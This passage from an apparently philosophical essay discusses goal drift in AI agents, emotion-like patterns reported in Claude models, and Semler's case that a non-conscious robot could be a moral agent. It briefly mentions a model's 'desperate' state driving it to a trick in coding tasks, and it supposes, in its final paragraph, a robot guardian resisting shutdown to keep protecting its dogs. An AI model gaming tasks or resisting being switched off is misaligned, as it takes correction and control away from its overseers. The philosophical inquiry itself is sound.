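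The engineers' instructions stayed the same throughout these tests, and only the model's compliance with them varied. That is a change in what has *force*, and it may not last. In the coding tasks, the "desperate" pattern faded once the trick had worked. So these experiments show how an affect-like state can temporarily divert a system from its task, but they don't show drift in the content of a final goal.

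Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state that belonged to the assistant. The patterns mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" pattern may track the child's fear and fade when the story ends. The model can still recover the emotional situation from earlier parts of a conversation.

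This is compatible with sentimentalism, because a sentiment can be a lasting disposition rather than a lasting feeling. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked for help keeping young, low-income customers with "high-spending behavior" engaged, and the "angry" pattern was active as the model worked out what was wrong with the request. If exploitation reliably produces this reaction, the model has something like a sentiment against it, even though no anger lasts from one conversation to the next. Any stability in this disposition would come from the model's training.

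Further training can change a model's dispositions, though. Anthropic reports that the training that turned Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant made patterns such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and patterns such as "enthusiastic" less active. Developers could presumably strengthen a disposition that supports a goal, or accidentally weaken it.

These results come from one model, and newer ones may work differently. But they are a reason not to assume that a language model's goals are purely cognitive, even if it feels nothing. A guardian built on such a model might respond differently to an injured dog and a dying yeast culture as soon as it learned that there was no vital force, because the stories it learned from contain a great deal of sympathy for dogs. It might then predictably adopt the goal of protecting sentient beings. This change would still be drift unless the guardian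 already accepted such reactions as a guide.

### Could an agent be moral without feeling anything?

Semler argues that a robot could be a moral agent without being conscious, which many philosophers think is impossible. A moral agent is one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler bases the argument on what a moral agent has to be able to do, which is act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why things are wrong.

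People often act on beliefs and intentions they aren't conscious of at the time, so Semler thinks a robot could act intentionally without consciousness. It is harder to show that a robot could have concepts such as pain. Raffaele Rodogno, a neo-sentimentalist, compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that detects colours. She can say which things are red, but Rodogno thinks she misses some of what the concept involves, such as why certain colours calm people. Semler replies that she can learn which colours are calming and even study the brain processes responsible. Similarly, a robot could know that people want pain to stop, that it affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

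That might be enough for the guardian to learn that dogs have a stronger claim to protection than yeast. Semler observes that people already understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what it is like to be one. Carissa Véliz objects that people can understand this only because they have felt *some* pain and pleasure. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. Semler also relies on the idea of a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. That example won't persuade anyone who thinks such a being would have to be conscious. The octopus example doesn't depend on zombies, but Véliz's objection applies to it directly.

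An agent could know all this and still not care. Semler answers that a robot without consciousness can have desires, including the desire to do what is right. If it believes that helping a stranger is right and helps for that reason, it acts for a moral reason. Semler grants that feelings make morality easier for humans, and that something else would have to motivate the robot.

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler adds that even a genuine moral agent of this kind shouldn't always take a human's place. It would have at most functional equivalents of emotions, and some roles involve relationships or forms of responsibility for which felt emotion matters. This claim is about who should make a decision and doesn't imply that the robot would decide badly.

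Semler also suggests that such a robot might care more about others than about itself, since satisfying its selfish desires would give it no pleasure. But it could still have instrumental reasons to put itself first. For example, a robot guardian might resist being switched off so that it could keep protecting its dogs.
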